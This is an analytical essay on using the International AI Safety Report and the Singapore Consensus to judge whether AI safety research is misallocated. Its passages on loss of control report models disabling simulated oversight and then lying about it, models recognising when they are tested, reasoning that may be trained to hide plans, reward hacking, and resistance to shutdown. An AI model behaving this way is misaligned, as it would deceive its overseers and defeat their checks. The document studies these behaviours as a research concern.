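# Scientific consensus documents as yardsticks for AI safety research priorities

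## The two documents and what it means to call research misallocated

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through abuse or through their wider effects on society. Money and researchers are scarce, and people who fund, review or analyse the field often disagree about which problems get too much of them and which too little. The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* often come up in these disagreements. Both are international consensus documents, in which a convened group of experts states what it agrees on after rounds of drafting and comment. Someone who wants to show that research effort has gone to the wrong places can use such a document as a yardstick and compare the actual distribution of effort with it. How well that works depends partly on the purpose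 of each document and partly on what the critic means by "the wrong places".

### The two documents

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support the work, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the Report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC, which summarises climate science for governments, as the inspiration. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They describe what they call an evidence dilemma for policymakers, their intended readers. Acting early may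 lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

The Singapore Consensus came out of a research meeting that the government of Singapore held on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the technical research that the participants broadly agreed was needed. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to a revised edition dated July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Bengio chairs the Report and also sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the 2025 text as a practical, shared research agenda for governments and developers, and say it will change with the technology.

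The Report synthesizes evidence about what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how people might manage it, and makes no specific policy recommendations. The Consensus is a list of research needs, which Bengio and colleagues call an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. The two overlap a little, though. The Report's founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), says that the Report should also "identify areas of research priority", and the 2026 edition does point out evidence gaps to guide future research. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that a risk's presence in the Report does not necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that it warrants policy action. The 2026 Consensus comes closer to offering a yardstick. It too insists that it is not a policy document, but it expresses the hope that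 it will inform research funding.

### The basic terms

Both documents concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. For example, the same chatbot can draft a complaint letter and debug a spreadsheet. Bengio and colleagues exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars from the scope of the Consensus, so an analyst who counted research on those cars would be measuring something the document does not cover.

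In the Report, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories, and by "risk" they mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Malicious use, or misuse, is the case where someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a fraudster who clones a daughter's voice and phones her father for money. In a malfunction, a system fails or acts outside what anyone intended, without anybody meaning harm: a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, and a customer relies on it. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society. When clients start to use chatbots for work that they used to give to freelance writers, the writers lose income, although nobody has attacked them and every system has worked as designed. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that writers' monthly earnings on an online labour platform had fallen by 5.2% four months after the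 release of ChatGPT. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the most capable models.)

The Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists loss of control under malfunctions and uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In a hypothetical case, a small firm lets an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, look after its servers. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, that is an ordinary malfunction, and the owner switches the agent off and restores a backup. If the agent has copied itself to machines that nobody can find and keeps working after the shutdown, the firm has lost control of it. The Report draws this line between present-day misbehaviour and loss of control proper. On evidence published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of the time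 lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By July 2026, the Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, described control-undermining behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing and as an early warning.

The categories overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, which would be both malicious use and a route to loss of control. Research on misuse is also often compared with research on loss of control, although misuse is a whole category and loss of control is only part of another.

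### Three meanings of "misallocated"

The word "misallocation" has no entry in the glossary of either document, and people who use it can mean quite different things.

A coverage claim is that some problem on the list gets no research. A proportion claim is that a problem gets less than its target share, the fraction of effort it should receive according to a yardstick with stated weights. If *a* is the problem's actual share and *t* its target share, the coverage claim is that *a* = 0, the proportion claim is that *a* < *t*, and the gap is *a* − *t*. A marginal value claim is that moving the next unit of money from one problem to another would avert more harm. This claim is stated without *a* or *t*. It depends on how much harm the last million spent on the first problem averts and how much the next million would avert on the second.

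A toy portfolio shows how much these can differ. Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on three problems. All the numbers are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Problem | Target | Actual | Harm averted by the last $1 million | Harm the next $1 million would avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | $4 million | $7 million | 6 | 5 |
| False answers from chatbots | $4 million | $3 million | 6 | 5 |
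| AI-made abuse images | $2 million | $0 | none spent | 1 |

No other division of the $10 million would avert more harm, even though critics of its coverage and proportions have their facts right. Abuse images get nothing against a target of 20%, and false answers get 30% against a target of 40%. Moving $1 million from fraud to abuse images would give up 6 units of averted harm and gain 1, while moving it to false answers would give up 6 and gain 5. Taking $1 million from false answers would also give up 6 units, and no other use of it would avert more than 5. Larger transfers would also reduce the harm averted, as long as each extra million spent on a problem averts no more than the one before it.

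In this example, a problem can deserve a fifth of the budget even though the first million would buy little, because the target reflects importance, meaning how much harm solving the problem would avert. Marginal value also depends on tractability, meaning how much progress extra money would buy. Child safety and image-based abuse are a real example. The Consensus says that the science there is "comparatively mature", and that the binding constraint is standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily strip out. If a good detection tool exists and platforms have not installed it, one more paper on detection will not protect many children. This doesn't show that research in this area is worthless, since the Consensus also calls for work on safeguards that survive when someone modifies an openly released model.

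Meeting the targets exactly would not prove that the money is well allocated either. Suppose the funder spends $4 million, $4 million and $2 million, so that neither complaint applies. If a new method means that the next million spent on false answers would avert 9 units of harm, while the last million spent on fraud averts 6, the funder would still do better by moving money from fraud to false answers, even though a table comparing spending with the targets would show no gaps.

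The claims coincide in one situation, when every doubling of spending on a problem averts the same fraction of its harm, whatever the problem. The best division of a budget is then exactly proportional to the size of the harms, and a problem with no funding is always worth a first dollar. Anyone who infers misallocation directly from a gap is assuming something like this, usually without saying so.

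The stated purposes of the two documents do not supply the missing assumption. Bengio and colleagues write that governments initiated the Report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. Severity and likelihood together measure a risk's importance, but not its tractability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's web page introducing the 2025 text, refers to research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable", but a valuable area may already have all the money it can use.

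### Level and composition

The level of safety research is how much of it people do in total, and its composition is how they divide it among problems. Some complaints about research effort concern only its level. Song and colleagues called in 2025 for accelerated investment to keep pace with commercial growth in AI capabilities, and the 2026 Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, says that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Both claims could be true even if every safety researcher in the world worked on the same problem. The 2026 Consensus also addresses composition, presenting agreement on "where research effort should go" as something that serves all parties.

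If the toy funder doubles every budget line, to $14 million, $6 million and nothing, the level of spending doubles but each gap stays the same. Shares and amounts can also move in opposite directions. If misuse research grows from $3 million out of a field's $10 million to $5 million out of $25 million, its share drops from 30% to 20% even though its funding grows by two thirds. A critic who sees only the shares may wrongly report that misuse research shrank.

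Level also affects which composition is best, so a division that is right at $10 million may be wrong at $100 million. As the budget in the toy portfolio grew, the returns on fraud and false answers would keep falling until the first million for research on abuse images became the best use of money. This matters for a funder with new money, who has to decide where the next grant goes but doesn't need to take money away from anyone.

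### The steps of the comparison

Comparing a consensus document with actual research takes six steps, each of which serves a decision of its own.

1. Read the documents and extract a list of problems, together with the limits of its scope. A funder needs the list to decide what a call for proposals should cover. A call that rests on the Consensus alone would leave out policy research, which its authors exclude.
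2. Turn the list into target shares by stating weights. This is where a funder decides how an ideal budget would look.
3. Count the research that people actually do, in papers, grants or researchers. The count tells a funder where others already spend, and so where a new programme would have company.
4. Match each paper or grant to a risk or research need, using a matching rule that says what counts towards what, and calculate the gaps. Reviewers can use the same rule to decide which heading a proposal falls under, and analysts can use the gaps to decide which headings to investigate.
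5. Interpret each gap by estimating what extra money would achieve. The decision here is whether to move funds.
6. Test the yardstick itself, by asking whether other experts or other weights would have produced a different answer. The result determines how much anyone should rely on the comparison, or whether to drop it.

Not every user needs all six. An analyst making a coverage claim needs a list, a count and a matching rule, but not weights. A proportion claim depends on the weights, which are safer to fix before counting, because an analyst who already knows that loss of control gets, say, 5% of papers can pick weights that make 5% look far too low or more than enough.

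## Reading the International AI Safety Report as a list of risks

The risk chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report has eight sections, one for each risk. Anyone who wants to use these eight risks as a yardstick needs to know who chose them, what evidence supports each, and why the previous year's list had thirteen.

### How the Report is made

In the declaration that followed the Bletchley Park summit, governments singled out risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, control problems and cybersecurity. They also recognised broader concerns such as fairness, accountability and privacy. An interim version of the Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Two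 shorter updates appeared in October and November 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its members. Some chose officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, and others chose professors or people from industry, such as Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary on Bengio's website, gives the number of nations for 2026 as 29. Bengio and colleagues do not name the United States among the countries on the 2026 panel.

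The panel gives technical feedback only. A team of more than 30 people writes the text under Bengio as Chair, and outside specialists review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. Because of this independence, no government has endorsed the list of risks. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, any individual contributor or even the Chair.

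The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement mostly by describing the range of opinion. The 2025 edition says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". It reports that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. It does not say how many experts held each view. A critic can therefore cite the Report as evidence that experts disagree about loss of control, but not for an estimate of how likely it is.

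### Malicious use

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for the eight risks as uneven. Some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, have robust empirical support, while for others they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. All of the evidence dates from before December 2025.

Criminals already use AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But experts have little agreed basis for judging how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how much abuse material circulates in schools, because most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

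Influence and manipulation is nearly the reverse case, with large experiments but little documented harm. In one experiment with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI models shifted opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved readers by 21.2 points, almost as much as real, human-written covert propaganda (23 points). Yet AI-generated items make up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. One possible reason is that distributing propaganda often costs more than producing it. Researchers also don't know whether AI is as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones.

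There is strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. It is much less clear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall. One security company reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but better detection or causes unrelated to AI could explain the rise. Defenders also benefit from AI, because they can use it to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software.

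The section on biological and chemical weapons relies on capability tests, not records of attacks. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Some experts argue that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Researchers can test this directly with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, and a more recent one found substantial help, on tasks that stood in for making a weapon. The early samples were small, however, and weapons treaties and national security laws restrict what researchers may test or publish.

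### Malfunctions

Unreliable AI systems have invented precedents in legal briefs, contributed to medical misdiagnoses and lost people money. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Fabricated answers had generally become less likely by the 2026 edition, but systems still made mistakes on complex tasks. There is less evidence about AI agents. Systematic tests of their reliability are few and follow no common standard. There is also little evidence about how groups of agents fail together in real use.

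Loss of control had caused no harm when the International AI Safety Report was published. The report gives three conditions for it: an AI system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the chance. Most of the evidence concerns early forms of the capabilities and comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes the tests less trustworthy. Some experts consider the worst outcomes implausible, while others think they could include human extinction. Bengio and colleagues want detailed threat models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how control could be lost. They also note that it is hard to say when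 a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory countermeasures.

### Systemic risks

National studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between overall employment and AI use or "exposure", an estimate of how much of a job AI could technically perform or assist with. Researchers often use exposure because they rarely know who uses AI at work. Several other studies found that employment had fallen for young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while employment for older workers in the same occupations had held steady or risen. Economists' forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

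Human autonomy is the capacity to set one's own goals and act on them. One clinical study found that three months after a hospital introduced AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. Tens of millions of people use AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that the chatbots relieve it or make no difference. OpenAI has reported signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users, or roughly a million people based on the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues cite. Nobody has long-term evidence yet, and outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems.

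### From thirteen risks to eight

The 2025 edition had the same three categories but a longer list.

| January 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *Malicious use* | | |
| Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Widened to include flattery and emotional dependence |
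| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Kept |
| *Malfunctions* | | |
| Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Kept |
| Bias | | Dropped |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
| *Systemic risks* | | |
| Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Kept |
| Global AI research divide | | Dropped |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | | Dropped |
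| Risks to the environment | | Dropped |
| Risks to privacy | | Dropped |
| Risks of copyright infringement | | Dropped |
| | Risks to human autonomy | Added |

Bengio and colleagues explain that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are looking at the broader social effects. They name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the new scope excludes. Their introduction doesn't separately explain why they added human autonomy, although they note in that section how quickly AI companions have grown since the previous edition.

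None of these reasons is that the dropped risks had shrunk. In 2025 Bengio listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established. An analyst who treated the 2026 list as complete would set a target of zero for research on bias only because two panels had divided the work between them. The frontier criterion also doesn't cleanly separate the risks that were kept from those that were dropped. Fake sexual images stayed in, although people can make them with free or cheap tools that require no expertise. Some of the dropped subjects still appear as examples under other headings. The 2026 section on reliability includes biased medical information and an agent that exposes a user's private image to an outside service.

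The narrowing also changed the proportions of the list. Systemic risks went from six of thirteen headings to two of eight, and malicious use from four of thirteen to four of eight. The editors had only changed the scope, but a reader who took the number of headings as a sign of importance would conclude that malicious use had grown from less than a third of the problem to half of it in about a year.

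The two updates of late 2025 revised the evidence but kept the same list of risks. In *First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, and they concentrated on areas where the evidence had changed most, such as biological risk, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. By January 2025, one company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium", and by October several companies had released models with extra safeguards.

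*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., November 2025) focuses on safeguards and risk management. It reports progress, but sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. It sorts technical safeguards by two goals, preventing misuse and preventing malfunctions. It lists no separate goal for systemic risks and leaves societal resilience to the 2026 edition. An analyst who counted only technical safeguards would therefore find very little under systemic risks. Part of the reason may be that the remedies for lost jobs or lonely users are often not technical.

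### Sorting by cause

Bengio and colleagues present the three categories as a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm, so a single category can contain harms of very different sizes. Malicious use ranges from a pupil making a fake nude image of a classmate to an attack with a biological weapon, and malfunctions range from a made-up legal citation to human extinction. Knowing that malicious use gets twice as many papers as malfunctions would not help a funder much, because the malicious use papers could all be about voice clones or all about pandemics.

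The International AI Safety Report attaches no weights to the eight risks. It describes loss of control as uncertain in likelihood and potentially extreme in severity, which is compatible with almost any weight. If two experts agree about the damage, but one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand, their weights for the same risk differ by a factor of 1,000. Loss of control takes up about eight pages, more than any other risk, and reliability about five, but page counts are a poor substitute for weights because a contested subject may simply take longer to explain.

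Because the categories overlap, a count across them can include the same experiment twice. In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI model that made slanted suggestions. After about five minutes, their own views had moved 13 percentage points towards the slant, and fewer than 30% had noticed it. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment under influence and manipulation, a malicious use risk, as evidence of how persuasive AI can be. They cite it again under human autonomy, a systemic risk, as evidence that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions.

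Both readings are fair. A company or a government could slant the suggestions on purpose, which would be malicious use. The slant could also come unintentionally from the training data. If millions of people then accepted the suggestions, public opinion would drift in a direction that no one had chosen, which is a systemic risk. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because it tested how participants reacted to the suggestions, not why suggestions might be slanted.

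An analyst might have 100 papers, of which 50 clearly concern malicious use, 20 malfunctions and 10 systemic risks, while the other 20 resemble this experiment. The lead of malicious use over systemic risks then depends on how she classifies those 20, even though the research is the same. It is 70 to 10 if she files them under malicious use, 50 to 30 if she files them under systemic risks, and 60 to 20 if she splits them evenly between the two.

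A different overlap complicates comparisons of misuse with loss of control. The section on loss of control covers active scenarios, in which AI systems undermine human control. In a passive version, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer events. Bengio and colleagues exclude this version from the section in a footnote and discuss similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. A researcher who studies the passive version may well say that she works on loss of control, but a count based on the Report's headings would put her papers under systemic risks.

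### Gaps in the evidence and amounts of research

The evidence gaps that Bengio and colleagues list under each risk may be the most useful part of the Report as a yardstick for research priorities, because they show what kind of work is missing for each. Studying crime with AI-generated content requires population surveys and better ways to report incidents. Labour economists need data on which workers use AI and what happens to them afterwards, and researchers studying loss of control need threat models and better tests. Funding would help with some of these gaps more than others. A funder could commission a survey of fraud victims fairly quickly, but a grant will not declassify data about weapons programmes or remove the legal risks of an uplift study.

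A lack of evidence is also a separate problem from a lack of protection. Better statistics on deepfakes would show how many people they deceive, but wouldn't make anyone harder to deceive. In one study, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most viewers were still fooled. This suggests a need for better countermeasures, however many deepfakes there are.

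Some passages do compare amounts of research. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention than those of biological risk, and that researchers have done less work on the jobs AI creates than on the jobs it displaces. They describe AI control as nascent. This field studies ways to manage AI systems that may act against their developers' intentions. They would also like to see more research of certain kinds, including larger uplift studies and more interdisciplinary work on people's relationships with AI. They don't support these remarks with paper counts, funding amounts or shares of total research. The remarks give an analyst reason to examine chemical risk, but they don't show that it is underfunded.

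The 2025 edition contains something closer to a research agenda. Bengio reported a broad consensus among researchers that progress on six questions would help, including how to assess risks reliably, how general-purpose AI models work internally and how to design them to behave reliably. The questions are unranked, and a single question can bear on several of the listed risks. A better understanding of how models work might help researchers detect a model that conceals its capabilities from testers, and might also explain why a chatbot invents court cases. The Singapore Consensus is organised around research needs of this sort rather than around harms.

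## Reading the Singapore Consensus as a list of research needs

Analysts can often sort technical papers more easily by research need than by harm. A technical paper usually describes a method, such as a new way to test a model or to watermark an image, and the method may help against several harms, or against one that the paper never mentions. But somebody still has to connect the needs to the harms. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus added a chapter that does this.

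### How the two editions came about

An eight-person planning committee, including Bengio and the computer scientists Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, wrote the first draft of the 2025 text. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, describe it as a synthesis of proposals from the first International AI Safety Report and from existing research agendas. They name 13 of these agendas, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The draft therefore summarised earlier lists and did not newly examine where money was going. The committee sent it to everyone at the April 2025 meeting, and the text changed over several rounds of written and in-person comments from participants.

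*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates that text. Its steering committee consists of all eight members of the first committee and six others. Participants in the second meeting discussed the revision on 18 and 19 May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that it brings together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The contributors took part as individuals, although some work for AI companies or research funders.

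Neither description of the process mentions a vote or a survey. Song and colleagues write that they tried to include the topics that researchers in academia, industry and civil society suggested. This is a good way to make a complete list, because a participant who thinks a topic is missing can ask for a paragraph on it. But a participant who thinks one topic deserves half as much money as another has no obvious place to say so.

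### Risk assessment, development and control

Both editions follow defence in depth, the engineering idea of layering several protections so that one can catch what another misses. The 2025 edition had three layers.

Research on risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be. The Singapore Consensus lists seven topics in this area: audits and benchmarks, forecasts of AI's effects on society, secure infrastructure for evaluations, the safety of the organisation around a system, the science of measurement, tests for dangerous capabilities, and assessments of loss-of-control risk.

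Of the seven, secure infrastructure probably needs the most explanation. An outside auditor might want to test whether a company's model could help someone make a weapon. A thief could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from an auditor who had a copy, and the company could train the model to pass if it had the test questions. Song and colleagues would like audits to work without the auditor directly accessing the weights or the company seeing exactly which tests the auditor runs. They write that this is technically possible, but that researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires, and engineers have to build the infrastructure.

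Development covers building a safe system. Developers specify how the system should behave and check that this is what people want. They then design and train the system to behave that way, and verify that it does. Topics include the choice of training data, resistance to malicious inputs, honesty, mathematical proofs of safety, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Researchers also have to test whether their safety methods work. One approach uses "model organisms", by analogy with the mice that medical researchers give a disease to test a treatment. Researchers might build a model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, then see whether a safety method detects it. Because they planted the trigger, they know what the method should find, which they would not know for an ordinary model.

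Control covers what people do once a system exists, which includes monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and trying to keep control of powerful systems that might resist. This part of the Singapore Consensus also covers tracking AI across the wider world and ends with a single paragraph on the resilience of society.

An off-switch is harder to build than it sounds, because a system may be running on many machines at once, and if it is driving a car, something else has to take over the steering when it stops. Song and colleagues treat these difficulties mainly as engineering problems. They discuss systems that act to prevent their own shutdown under a separate topic, the control of very powerful AI. That topic includes corrigibility, which is research on ways to make a system accept shutdown or a change of goals from an authorised user.

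The boundaries between the areas depend on what someone counts as "the system". Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. By their definitions, work on the filter is development if the filter is part of the system, and control if the system is only the language model behind it. (The caption in which they discuss this example numbers the areas differently, apparently by mistake.)

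### Societal resilience as a fourth area

The 2026 edition expands the paragraph on resilience into a whole area. Bengio and colleagues say that incidents of misuse and malfunction have grown, and they take this as a sign that prevention alone is not enough. They worry especially about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter answers and suspend customers, but once a model's weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The remaining option is to help the rest of society cope, for example by repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or pooling reports of AI incidents as aircraft manufacturers do with accident data.

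Some of the new resilience area comes from the 2025 edition, which listed watermarks, tools for tracing where a model came from, and user monitoring under control. The 2026 edition also moves research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer from development to control. An analyst who sorted 2025 papers by the first edition and 2026 papers by the second might report that resilience research had grown sharply at the expense of control, even if everyone had carried on with the same work. To compare the two years, the analyst needs to sort both sets of papers by the same edition.

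The topics changed as well. Open-weight models, AI agents and interactions between agents now have their own sections, while off-switches, corrigibility, model organisms and the science of measurement no longer do. (A companion report on managing the risks of agents includes an idea similar to the off-switch, "interruptibility", as one of ten principles.) Bengio and colleagues attribute the additions to events of the past year, such as the spread of agents, but do not explain the removals.

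A topic can disappear from a list because researchers have solved it, because the writers merged it with another topic, or because they ran out of space. Only the first would be a good reason to spend less on it. That explanation seems unlikely for corrigibility, since Bengio and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a growing problem.

### From harms to research topics

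The 2026 chapter "Research Priorities by Policy Area" connects the research needs to harms. For each of seven policy areas, Bengio and colleagues say what is at stake and list the research directions that "experts judge most urgent", with references to sections of the main text. The table sorts their suggestions by the four research areas.

| Policy area | Risk assessment | Development | Control | Societal resilience |
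|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Threat models, harder capability tests | Retraining open models for harm, as a test | – | Defensive tools, faster repairs, detection of coordinated agents, incident reports |
| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies, risk thresholds | Filters for training data, lasting removal of dangerous knowledge | – | Screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Measuring how often the harm occurs | Filters for training data, removal of "nudification" abilities | – | Detection tools, watermarks, labels |
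| Mental health and consumer protection | Broad screening before release, cautious trials | Preventing flattery of users' harmful beliefs | – | Spotting vulnerable users, incident reports |
| AI agents in the economy | Benchmarks closer to real use | Confined environments, defences against hidden instructions | Live monitoring and intervention | Identification of agents |
| Open-weight models | – | Worst-case tests, filters, removal of dangerous abilities | – | Tracing models, preparing society for misuse |
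| Loss of control | Tests that work on models that recognise them, red lines | – | Checks on AI overseers, readable reasoning, non-agentic guardrails | Measuring how far AI automates AI research |

**Cyber misuse.** The aim is to keep evaluation and defence ahead of offence. Researchers first need threat models, because they cannot test whether an AI system would help attackers until they know what attackers would use it for. They also need harder tests, because existing ones keep becoming too easy for the most capable systems. Testing an open-weight model has to include deliberately retraining it to do harm before its release, to see what attackers could do with it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers rarely do this, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

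Other suggestions concern defence. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a vulnerability helps defenders only if someone repairs it before an attacker exploits it, so faster discovery by AI tools makes faster repair more important. The list ends with ways to detect when many deployed agents are working together on an attack, and shared reports of serious incidents.

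**Child safety.** Bengio and colleagues consider the science here comparatively mature, but the four kinds of work they list are at different stages. Adoption is the obstacle mainly for detection tools, watermarks and labels that record where an image came from.

Keeping an open-weight model from undressing people in photographs is a harder scientific problem, because a user can train the ability back in. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best methods for making a model "unlearn" something withstand only several hundred steps of such retraining. Removing the relevant material from the training data may work better. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues did this with text about biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models that developers had protected only after the initial training.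 But the experiment was limited to biology, and researchers don't know which other abilities they could keep out of a model this way.

The remaining task is to measure how often these harms occur and how they affect children. Bengio and colleagues cite UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

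**Loss of control.** Developers now use AI systems for much of their internal safety testing and oversight, and Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to understand and control that work. This is difficult partly because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. When Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's outputs so often indicated awareness of the test that Apollo concluded it could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The chapter therefore calls for tests that still work on such models, and for clear red lines on abilities that would help a system escape control.

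Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But if developers train a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to hide its plans instead of dropping them. Another approach is to let one AI system supervise another, which leaves the problem of checking the supervisor. Bengio and colleagues also suggest non-agentic guardrails, which would pursue no goals of their own and would only estimate whether an agent's proposed action is unsafe, so that they could block it if necessary. Finally, they call for ways to measure the share of AI research that AI systems now do, and for secure ways to keep outside authorities informed about the most powerful systems that companies use internally.

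The Singapore Consensus also uses "loss of control" more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. It includes the passive scenarios and the possibility that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. An analyst who uses both documents therefore has to say which definition she is using in her counts.

### Limits of the policy chapter

Analysts should be cautious about the table's empty cells. The chapter lists no development research under loss of control, yet the main text has a passage on "reward hacking", in which a system exploits loopholes in how its developers score it. The executive summary also calls for alignment methods that withstand attempts to undermine control. An analyst who used the chapter as a matching rule would have to leave much of this work out of the loss-of-control count.

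Five sections of the main text do not appear under any policy area: those on honesty, trustworthy interaction between agents, quantitative verification, interpretability, and infrastructure and institutions for agents. The chapter mentions ways to identify agents but refers to a different section for them. These omissions seem more likely to come from a wish to keep the chapter short than from a belief that honesty in AI systems is irrelevant to every area of policy. Jobs have no policy area either, although the International AI Safety Report has a section on them and the main text of the Consensus mentions labour among the subjects for field tests.

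The opposite problem is that some needs appear under most policy areas. Five of the seven areas refer to the section on evaluating AI systems. A paper on more reliable tests might help with both cyberattacks and loss of control, and an analyst who credits it to only one will make the other look more neglected than it is.

### Where science is not the constraint

Bengio and colleagues also raise the problem of adoption in areas other than child safety. In the section on tracing AI-generated content, they call standardisation and integration into applications the largest barrier to impact. For secure evaluations, they describe a gap between what auditors' infrastructure could do and what companies have put in place. They also write that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods, such as monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try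 to make a system misbehave.

The Singapore Consensus goes further in its conclusion, saying that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing risks. It says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it. This complicates any argument that a serious harm shows a shortage of research.

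Bengio and colleagues do treat part of the adoption problem as a research question. They ask which processes inside organisations lead to missing or insufficient safeguards, and how to design better incentives.

### What "priority" means in such a text

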